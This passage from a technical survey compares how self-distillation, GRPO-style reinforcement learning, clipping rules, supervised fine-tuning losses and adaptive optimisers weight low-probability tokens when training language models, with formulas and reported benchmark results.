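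A response's scores add up to the pointwise mutual information between the response and the feedback, given the problem. If a response raises the probability of "all tests passed" from 20% to 80%, its scores add up to log 4, or about 1.39, however many tokens it has.

Under this reading, a large ratio on an unlikely token is informative, because a token that becomes ten times as likely once the model sees the feedback must also make the feedback ten times as likely. But this result depends on the consistency assumption, which Shen and colleagues describe as an interpretation, not something training guarantees. The assumption seems least reliable for very small probabilities, where a tiny absolute error can create a tenfold ratio. The result is also exact only when teacher and student have the same parameters, and in practice the teacher's lag behind the student's.

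High mutual information doesn't guarantee useful credit. In one programming example, the word "import" and a stock phrase about solving the problem efficiently scored as high as the choice of algorithm. Such text can accompany successful programs whatever the problem is.

CREDIT, their correction, swaps in an unrelated problem $x'$ from the same training batch while keeping the response and feedback. If the teacher still considers a token likely, the token is probably generic. The method subtracts a fraction $\lambda$ of that log-probability:

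$$R_t = r_t - \lambda \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x', z, y_{<t})$$

CREDIT corrects the comparison but not the scale, and it adds a new reward for unlikely tokens. It subtracts $\lambda$ times the token's log-probability under an unrelated problem. Since a log-probability is never positive, this never lowers a score, and it raises the scores of unlikely tokens most. At the usual $\lambda = 0.1$, a token with a probability of 35% under the unrelated problem gains 0.10, and one with a probability of 0.01% gains 0.92. Shen and colleagues describe part of this term as a bonus against generic responses. But a token can be unlikely under an unrelated problem either because it is specific to the current problem or because it is unlikely under any problem.

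The correction also moves the training target past the teacher. Setting the average update to zero gives a student with

$$\pi^*(v) \propto \frac{\pi_T(v \mid x, z)}{\pi_T(v \mid x', z)^{\lambda}}$$

Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.1% for the current problem and 0.001% for the unrelated one, and gives a second token 50% for both. The first token starts out 500 times less likely than the second. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it is still about 170 times less likely, so the target barely changes in practice. At $\lambda = 1$ it would become 100 times more likely than the second. CREDIT also limits the loss to a set of likely tokens at each position, which excludes many of the strangest candidates.

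A small correction worked best on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Accuracy was highest with $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 0.1 and fell steadily above that. Shen and colleagues attribute the fall to a feedback loop in which a strong correction weakens the useful signal, the model becomes more generic, and the signal weakens further. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the part of the score specific to the problem shrank from about 0.18 to 0.07 during training. The researchers did not check whether unlikely tokens gained probability.

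At $\lambda = 0.1$ the gains over self-distillation were modest in most tests. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 49.8%. Across four science subjects and a tool-use test, the average rose from 66.0% to 67.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 63.8% to 68.2% for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. More than half of the OLMo gain came from biology, where accuracy rose from 42.0% to 54.1%, but each of those two figures has a margin of error of more than 11 points. These results also use each run's best score during training, which inflates the scores of all the methods.

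The teacher's input can matter more than the correction. In runs where the student wrote out its thinking first, Shen and colleagues tried giving the teacher only that thinking. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose to 57.1% by step 35, then fell to 26.7%. Giving the teacher only the solution was the most stable choice.

### Contrasting a picture with a black image

Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Contrastive Self-Distillation*, do without solutions altogether. Their teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, predicts each next token twice, once with the real image and once with a black image of the same size. The log-ratio $\Delta$ between the two predictions is high for tokens that depend on what the picture shows. The student's target is

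$$q(v) \propto p_{\text{image}}(v)\, e^{\alpha \Delta(v)}$$

With the default $\alpha = 1$, this equals the amplification formula with $k = 2$ and the black-image prediction as the starting point. The target therefore lies past the teacher's own prediction by design. To keep out absurd tokens, the method applies the plausibility constraint from contrastive decoding to the real-image prediction, with the same cutoff of 0.1. The comparison isolates the picture's content. The constraint partly corrects the scale by removing unlikely tokens, but the method still ranks the rest by ratio.

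Liang and colleagues tested the constraint by removing it from a 2-billion-parameter model's training. For the first 60 steps, the runs with and without it were indistinguishable. By step 90, where the main experiments stop, the unconstrained run was 3.8 points behind. By step 150, its accuracy had fallen to 55.6%, 9.8 points behind. This is direct evidence that the contrast harms training when it can promote unlikely tokens.

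We would expect this delay when a teacher follows its student. In the four-token example, with the first model's probabilities for the black image and the second's for the real one, the target for D is only 0.95% in the first round. If the teacher then adopts that target while the black-image predictions stay fixed, the exponent doubles to 4 in the second round and D's target rises to 43%. After a third round it is almost 100%. Real teachers change much more slowly, and their black-image predictions change too, but the same compounding could turn a harmless distortion into a collapse.

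The constraint excludes D from the start but doesn't stop the compounding among plausible tokens. C would rise from 14.9% to about 68% after three rounds.

Other runs with the same model show how much each part contributes:

| Training | Mean accuracy on seven tests (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 62.69 |
| Constraint without contrast ($\alpha = 0$) | 64.84 |
| Full method, black image | 67.49 |
| Full method, blurred image instead of black | 64.00 |
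| Full method, reverse KL instead of forward KL | 64.43 |

Training on the teacher's plausible tokens alone, without any contrast, produced nearly half of the total gain. The contrast added another 2.65 points, well above the standard deviation of 0.51 across three repeated runs. Every contrast strength from 0.75 to 2 came within 0.6 points of the best result.

Contrasting with the blurred image did worse than using no contrast. A blurred image still shows roughly what is in the scene, so subtracting its prediction removes some of the useful signal. Bendre and colleagues gave the same explanation for the weak results of contrastive decoding. Using the contrast only at decoding time lowered this model's accuracy by 0.20 points.

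The reverse KL raises the probability of unlikely tokens slowly, so the forward KL's advantage suggests that some tokens with low probability under the student needed to become more likely. Here the constraint determines which unlikely tokens should become more likely, and the forward KL raises their probability quickly.

Liang and colleagues tested the full method on six models. It improved all six, by 1.86 to 4.80 points, and on each one beat self-distillation in which the teacher's prompt contained the answer.

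### The policy shift as a fixed reward

Direct-OPD, the method of Feng and colleagues, compares two stages of training instead of two prompts. It rewards a student for tokens that reinforcement learning made more likely in a smaller model. Subtracting the small model's log-probability from before reinforcement learning removes the preferences it already had, including many stylistic ones. A 7-billion-parameter student that started at 56.7% on the 2024 AIME fell to about 50% when it imitated a small model that had reached 51.3% through reinforcement learning. With Direct-OPD, the student rose to 63.1%.

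Qwen3-1.7B also improved, from 48.3% to 58.3%, and Qwen3-4B, which was already far ahead of the small model, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. A second pair of small models, from a different training pipeline, produced similar gains. With the first pair, all three students finished above their teacher on the 2024 AIME. The second pair's teacher was much stronger, at 72.5%, and its two students finished below it, at 59.0% and 61.2%. These scores don't measure whether the students also moved towards tokens with large ratios and low probabilities.

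Three parts of the method work against that. It scores only the student's K most likely tokens at each position, it weights each score by the student's probability, and it penalises divergence from the student's starting point. None of them fully corrects the scale:

- The K candidates can include very unlikely tokens. If the student gives its first choice 99%, all the others share the remaining 1%, so any of them may be a low-low token.
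- The student's probability keeps the update for such a token small at first. But the reward is fixed, so the weight grows as the token gains probability. Weighting slows the drift without changing where it leads.
- The penalty does change the destination, but its proper strength depends on the log-ratio's unknown scale.

Feng and colleagues therefore adjust the penalty during training. After each step they compute the mean weighted reward on the student's text, then raise the penalty by 1% if the mean is positive and lower it by 1% if it is negative. A large positive mean can mean that the student has drifted into text unfamiliar to both small models. In their runs the adjustment brought the mean reward close to zero. Because it depends only on the sign of an average, it would not correct for a few extreme tokens that others balance out.

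Runs with fixed penalties support the warning against maximising the reward. The best penalty differed between pairs of models, and in some settings a higher reward went with lower accuracy.

Varying the response length gives a similar result. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for 40 steps on responses of up to 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 tokens. The 6,000-token run moved the student furthest in the direction that the policy shift rewards, but it scored 45.6% on the AIME, compared with 48.8% for the 2,000-token run. Feng and colleagues suggest that text late in a long response is unfamiliar to both small models, so the ratio of their probabilities is large but unreliable.

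That explanation fits the complaint about unlikely tokens, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect. Longer responses also change which parts of the reasoning receive training and how many tokens enter each update. The main experiments vary the penalty and the length but leave the candidate rule unchanged. A run that dropped candidates below a plausibility cutoff, as Liang and colleagues did for images, would test the explanation more directly.

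## Training runs that give unlikely tokens more or less weight

Unlikely tokens can get larger updates even when the score contains no log-ratio, because the gradient of a log-probability is larger when the probability is low. This happens in ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO, which gives every token in a response the same advantage, and in supervised fine-tuning, which gives every token of the reference text the same weight in the loss. In these settings, researchers can therefore change only the weight on unlikely tokens and test whether large updates on them are harmful in themselves.

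### Gradient size and probability

When training reinforces a token with probability $p$, the size of the gradient on the logits depends on $1-p$, as in the Qwen team's formula. It ranges from about $1-p$, when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the vocabulary, to $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$, when one other token has all of it. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* that similar bounds hold at every layer, as long as there are limits on how much each layer stretches or shrinks its input.

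The factor $1-p$ mainly separates near-certain tokens from all the others. It is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 99%, 0.9 for one at 10% and 0.9999 for one at 0.01%. "Unlikely" therefore covers a much wider range of tokens in these studies than the low-low tokens in DIAL-OPD. For example, Yang and colleagues compare tokens below 25% with tokens above 75%.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. Updating on only the tokens with a probability below 25% changed the probabilities of the likely tokens more than updating on the likely tokens themselves. An ordinary update on all tokens should have made every token with a positive advantage more likely, but among those with a probability above 75%, it did so for slightly fewer than half. These updates used plain gradient descent. Developers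 usually train with Adam, which rescales each parameter's update, so the imbalance could differ in a real run.

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) gives a larger figure. Tokens with probabilities below 20% produced a gradient whose norm was 409% of the full gradient's, compared with 50% for tokens above 80%. The unlikely tokens' gradient was also closer in direction to the full gradient. The average angle between their main directions was 27.8°, compared with 42.9° for the likely tokens, where 90° would mean no overlap.

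The most likely explanation seems to be that the calculation averages over the selected tokens alone, which allows a part to exceed the whole. Near-certain tokens have almost no gradient, so including them lowers the average. The 409% would then describe the average for unlikely tokens, not their share of the update. If tokens with a probability below 20% made up a tenth of the text, their contribution to the full gradient would be about 41% of its length.

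### Shrinking and reordering the updates

Yang and colleagues tested two remedies. Advantage Reweighting multiplies each token's advantage by

$$\alpha p + (1-\alpha)$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, the setting used for the puzzles, a token with a probability near zero keeps 70% of its advantage, and a token with a probability of 1 keeps all of it. This correction is mild, since the logit of a token at 1% still gets about 7 times the push of one at 90%, compared with about 10 times without the correction.

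The other remedy, Lopti, trains first on tokens with probability below 50% and then, in a separate pass, on those above. If the first pass wrongly lowers a likely token's probability $p$, that token's $1-p$ grows, so the second pass corrects it more strongly.

On the puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter model improved on GRPO's result by 35.9% with reweighting, 38.5% with Lopti and 46.2% with both. These are relative gains, and they came mostly from the harder puzzles. In mathematics the gains were much smaller:

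| Training set | GRPO | With reweighting | With Lopti |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 problems of mixed difficulty | 38.98% | 40.01% | 39.59% |
| 57,000 problems | 39.83% | 41.09% | 40.66% |

Lopti improves training without reducing any token's advantage. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order of its updates, training did worse than GRPO and collapsed after the fourth of five epochs. The reversed version takes as many steps as Lopti, so extra steps can't explain Lopti's gain. The results suggest that updates on unlikely tokens do harm partly by disturbing the likely ones, and that a developer can repair this damage without discarding the updates.

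The evidence for reweighting is weaker because the results depend on the value of $\alpha$. On the puzzles, values outside 0.2 to 0.3 could do worse than plain GRPO, and on mathematics, $\alpha$ had to be 0.1.

### Clipping as a proportional limit

GRPO has a rule that works against unlikely tokens. Developers often take several update steps on the same batch of responses. To keep the model from moving too far, GRPO tracks the ratio between each token's current probability and its probability when the model wrote it. If a token has a positive advantage, its own gradient drops to zero once the ratio exceeds $1+\epsilon$, usually 1.2. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below $1-\epsilon$, usually 0.8.

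This limit is proportional, like the log-ratio, but its effect is the opposite, because it allows an unlikely token a much smaller absolute rise than a likely one:

| Starting probability | Highest value at a limit of 1.2 | Highest value at a limit of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.012% | 0.013% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 36% | 39% |
| 80% | 96% | no limit |

DAPO, a variant of GRPO from Yu and colleagues (2025), raises only the upper limit. This is meant to prevent entropy collapse, in which the model's choices narrow until it rarely tries an alternative. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* set DAPO's upper limit at 1.3 in its comparison runs. The limit applies separately to each batch, so small differences in it compound. A token that starts at a probability of 1% and rises as far as the rule allows each time needs 22 batches to pass 50% with a limit of 1.2,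 and 15 with a limit of 1.3. In practice it needs many more, because the model must also write the token in a successful response. Updates on other tokens can also push a token's probability past the limit.

Unlikely tokens also reach the clipping limit sooner. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* shows that after a small step, the variance of the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities is roughly proportional to $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the token's probability. A fit to real training data gave an exponent of 1.90 ± 0.14, close to the predicted 2. With DAPO's limits and 16 updates per batch, clipping removed 35–50% of tokens with probabilities below 40%, but only 5–15% of those with probabilities above 80%.

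Clipping also complicates attempts to give unlikely tokens less weight. Le, Ngo Van and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping*, multiply each token's ratio by a weight that increases with the token's logit, and then clip the product. If the weight is below 0.8, a token with a negative advantage starts beyond the usual lower limit and gets no update from its advantage. The method can therefore remove negative updates on unlikely tokens, which cause squeezing, as well as shrink positive ones.

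Le and colleagues report large gains over GRPO. Accuracy on the islander puzzles rose from 42% to 63% with a 3-billion-parameter model, and average accuracy in question answering with tools rose from 13.84% to 27.29%. They justify the weights with a bound on the error on new problems. The bound is lower when the gradient is smaller. But halving the whole loss would also halve the gradient, so the bound alone doesn't explain why unlikely tokens in particular should get less weight.

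### Evidence that uncertain tokens drive learning

Wang and colleagues (2025) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*. They trained only on the 20% of tokens written where the model was most uncertain, measured by the entropy of its next-token distribution. According to *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?*, Wang and colleagues reported faster learning and higher accuracy, and argued that reasoning branches at these tokens. Such tokens usually have low or moderate probability.

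The proposed explanation for the conflicting results is that Yang and colleagues took 2 updates per batch, while Wang and colleagues took 16. With few updates, most unlikely tokens stay within the clipping limits, and their large gradients dominate the update. With many updates, clipping removes a large share of these tokens, and more likely tokens dominate instead. A formula for the average update supports this explanation, but it assumes that a token's advantage determines how far its ratio moves, with no noise. The reversal also depends on the distribution of token probabilities, which the calculation takes from one model's text. Measured gradient norms in Qwen2.5-7B did show the reversal.

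The accuracy results only partly support the account. The next table shows a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests and a 3-billion-parameter model's scores on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle.

| Method | Mathematics, 2 updates | Mathematics, 16 updates | Countdown, 2 updates | Countdown, 16 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting and Lopti | 33.42 | 26.47 | 65.82 | 57.41 |
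| Most uncertain 20% of tokens | 35.41 | 35.02 | 70.58 | 73.76 |
| Other 80% of tokens | 35.62 | 30.11 | 61.81 | 74.04 |
| DAPO | 38.70 | 35.97 | 73.27 | 74.38 |
| ACPO | 39.86 | 38.66 | 75.74 | 76.27 |

As predicted, holding back unlikely tokens did much more harm with 16 updates than with 2. But even with 2 updates, where it should have helped, it did much worse than DAPO, which treats all tokens alike apart from clipping. This may be an unfair test of Yang and colleagues' remedies, because the mathematics runs combined both remedies and set $\alpha$ to 0.3. For mathematics, Yang and colleagues recommend using only one remedy and found that an $\alpha$ of 0.1 worked best. On a third task, answering questions about tables, the combination slightly beat DAPO with the 7-billion-parameter model at both settings.

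Training on only the uncertain 20% of tokens never beat DAPO in these columns, but with 16 updates it came within a point of DAPO on both tasks, so uncertain tokens are hard to dismiss as noise.

Low probability and high uncertainty are also different properties. If the model gives one token 95% and writes another that had 0.5%, the written token was unlikely, but the model was not uncertain. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens, each has only 5%, and the model is choosing among equally likely alternatives. In the mathematics runs, the great majority of the tokens that clipping removed were unlikely ones written where the model strongly favored another token. Selecting tokens by uncertainty avoids these. The plausibility constraint from contrastive decoding would make a similar distinction, because it compares each token's probability with that of the most likely token.

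ACPO, the method that *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* proposes, loosens the limits for unlikely tokens. It sorts tokens into five groups by their original probability and sets each group's limit to

$$\epsilon_b = 0.2 + 3\sigma_b$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation of the ratio within the group. With a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, a token at 1% could rise to 1.8% instead of 1.2%. ACPO had the best score in 15 of 18 comparisons, and it clipped fewer than 20% of tokens in every group.

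On Countdown, raising DAPO's upper limit for all tokens to the largest value that ACPO used improved the score from 73.27 to 74.65 with 2 updates and from 74.38 to 75.86 with 16. This simpler change gave more than half of ACPO's gain in one case and more than three-quarters in the other. Likely tokens seldom reach the upper limit, so raising it mostly affects unlikely ones.

Some limit is still necessary, since removing clipping altogether raised the gradient norm to about 200 times its usual value. CISPO, which caps the ratio but keeps every token's gradient, scored about as well as DAPO on mathematics but fell to 55.12 on Countdown with 16 updates.

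### Losses for supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a reference answer that it did not generate, which can contain tokens the model gives low probability. The standard loss is the sum of $-\log p$ over the answer's tokens, where $p$ is the model's probability for each token. This loss pushes each token's logit up with strength $1-p$, so the least likely tokens get the largest push.

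Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, compared this loss with others from the family $(1-p^\alpha)/\alpha$, which uses the same powers as PowerOPD. The push on the reference token becomes $p^\alpha(1-p)$:

| Probability of reference token | Log-likelihood ($\alpha \to 0$) | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | about $10^{-40}$ |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.0099 | about $10^{-20}$ |
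| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.035 |

Minimising the loss with $\alpha = 1$ maximises the average probability of the reference tokens. For a reference token with probability $p$, the upward push on its logit is $p(1-p)$. This contains the same factor $p$ as the average policy-gradient update, so the loss barely raises the logit of a token the model would almost never write.

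Other methods make similar changes. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), from Wu and colleagues, is essentially the $\alpha = 1$ loss. *ProFit* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the log-likelihood loss but skips every token whose probability is below a threshold. The loss in *Don't Force the Fit* limits the gradient from unlikely tokens and otherwise stays close to the standard loss.

The shared justification is that a correct answer can take many forms. If a model would begin with "So" and the reference begins with "Hence", log-likelihood training makes a large update over a word choice that doesn't matter. Liu and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to label tokens in reference answers as essential or interchangeable, and found that interchangeable tokens dominated the low-probability range. Training only on the unlikely tokens gave worse results than training on all tokens.

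### Strong and weak base models

Li and colleagues found that the best loss depends on how well the base model already predicts the training text. They tested eight base models on 27 benchmarks in seven domains and used the average probability of the training tokens as a rough measure of strength. Before training, this average was about 0.8 in mathematics, about 0.5 in medicine, and about 0.01 for puzzles in which the model must read a word drawn in large letters made of text characters. The table shows accuracy in percent.

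| Task and model | Before training | Log-likelihood | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.56 |
| Mathematics, DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.49 | 11.10 | 19.11 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.75 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.59 | 35.13 | 35.02 |
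| Letter puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 1.34 | 0.00 |
| Letter puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

Giving unlikely tokens less weight worked clearly better in mathematics, made little difference in medicine and failed completely on the puzzles. "Strong" describes how well a model predicts the training text, not how well it solves problems, so Llama-3.1-8B counts as strong in mathematics although it solved fewer than 1% of the test problems before training.

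Two further tests suggest that the unlikely tokens themselves cause the difference in mathematics. Keeping the log-likelihood loss but skipping tokens with a probability below 20% worked about as well as $\alpha = 1$ on all four models. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the least likely tenth of the tokens accounted for most of the damage, and training on only the most likely tenth beat ordinary training on all tokens.

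The $\alpha = 1$ loss is meant to raise the average probability of the training tokens, but on the puzzles that average reached only 0.32 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.65 under the log-likelihood loss. The $\alpha = 1$ loss therefore failed because the model learned slowly, not because the two losses have different goals. Almost all the tokens that the model needed to learn started at probabilities where this loss's push is close to zero. After training with it, the model's answers were also less similar to the correct ones than before.

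The pattern held in other domains. The $\alpha = 1$ loss did better on code, and log-likelihood did better on instructions in languages with little training data. Li and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on the same general instruction data. Log-likelihood did better at 3 billion parameters, and $\alpha = 1$ did better at 14 billion. A theorem supports this reversal, but it covers only the first instant of training and assumes a weak model gives every token the same probability.

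Liu and colleagues' results fit this pattern in part. They trained five models on 2,000 general instruction examples and averaged accuracy over five tests:

| Model | Before training | Log-likelihood | DFT | ProFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.67 | 28.51 | 30.20 | 31.49 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.92 | 41.39 | 50.30 | 52.33 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.08 | 51.20 | 56.38 | 58.72 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 23.07 | 28.03 | 27.10 | 28.54 |
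| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.07 | 26.70 | 22.38 | 27.04 |

ProFit gained 3 to 11 points over log-likelihood on the Qwen models but at most half a point on the other two models, where DFT did worse than log-likelihood. The two groups' results conflict on Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues found that the $\alpha = 1$ loss raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 17.59% with log-likelihood to 25.29%, but in Liu and colleagues' runs the nearly identical DFT lowered it from 24.75% to 17.65%. Li and colleagues trained on a large set of mathematics solutions, so the difference may come from the training text. If so, a developer would have to measure how well a model predicts the particular dataset rather than rely on the model's general reputation in mathematics.

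### Rewarding a likely reference answer

The same choice between probability and log-probability arises if reinforcement learning rewards a chain of reasoning by how likely it makes a known correct answer. Suppose a model writes four chains for one problem, and they give the answer probabilities of 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. GRPO turns these rewards into the following advantages:

| Probability of the answer | Reward is the probability | Reward is the log-probability |
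|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | −0.66 | −1.34 |
| 0.01% | −0.64 | −0.45 |
| 0.1% | −0.42 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 1.72 | 1.34 |

When the reward is the plain probability, GRPO suppresses the third chain, even though that chain makes the answer 100 times as likely as the first chain does. GRPO reinforces it if the log-probability is used instead. The log-probability therefore distinguishes better between partly useful attempts at problems the model can't yet solve, much as the log-likelihood loss helps a weak model. However, a rise from 0.001% to 0.1% may reflect only a change in format or wording.

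### Optimisers and rare tokens

Even with the log-likelihood loss, Adam and similar optimisers can keep the probability of rare tokens too low, as Kar (2026) shows in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*. "Rare" here means rare in the training data, whereas the other studies concern tokens that are unlikely in a particular context.

The cause is the way these optimisers scale their steps. A rare token's logit gets a small downward push on most steps, when the token is absent from the batch, and a large upward push on the few steps when it appears. The optimiser divides each push by a running average of the size of recent ones. That average is highest just after the token appears, so the upward push shrinks most. As the average decays over the following steps, the downward pushes grow.

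For RMSProp, a simpler relative of Adam, Kar calculates where the two forces balance. If a token appears at regular, widely spaced intervals, its final probability as a share of its true frequency is

$$\frac{\kappa}{2\,(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}$$

where $\kappa$ is the interval in steps multiplied by $1-\beta_2$, and $\beta_2$ sets how slowly the running average forgets. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and an appearance every 100 steps, $\kappa$ is 5 and the token ends at 22% of its true frequency. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$ it would end at about 98%. A lower learning rate doesn't help because it shrinks the upward and downward steps equally.

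The bias is worse when tokens appear at irregular intervals. In a simulation with random arrivals and $\kappa$ near 5, rare tokens ended at about 3% of their frequency. Kar also trained a small language model on artificial text whose true probabilities were known. With Adam and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the rarest tokens got about 7% of the probability they should have had, compared with about 80% under plain gradient descent with momentum and 94% under Adam with $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

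Kar's evidence comes only from small synthetic problems. In pretraining, a batch can contain millions of tokens, so only extremely rare ones are absent for long. Fine-tuning often uses much smaller batches, and with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ a substantial part of the vocabulary could be affected. Comparisons between losses could then also depend on the optimiser, because it may weaken the effect of a large gradient on an unlikely token when that token is also rare in the data.
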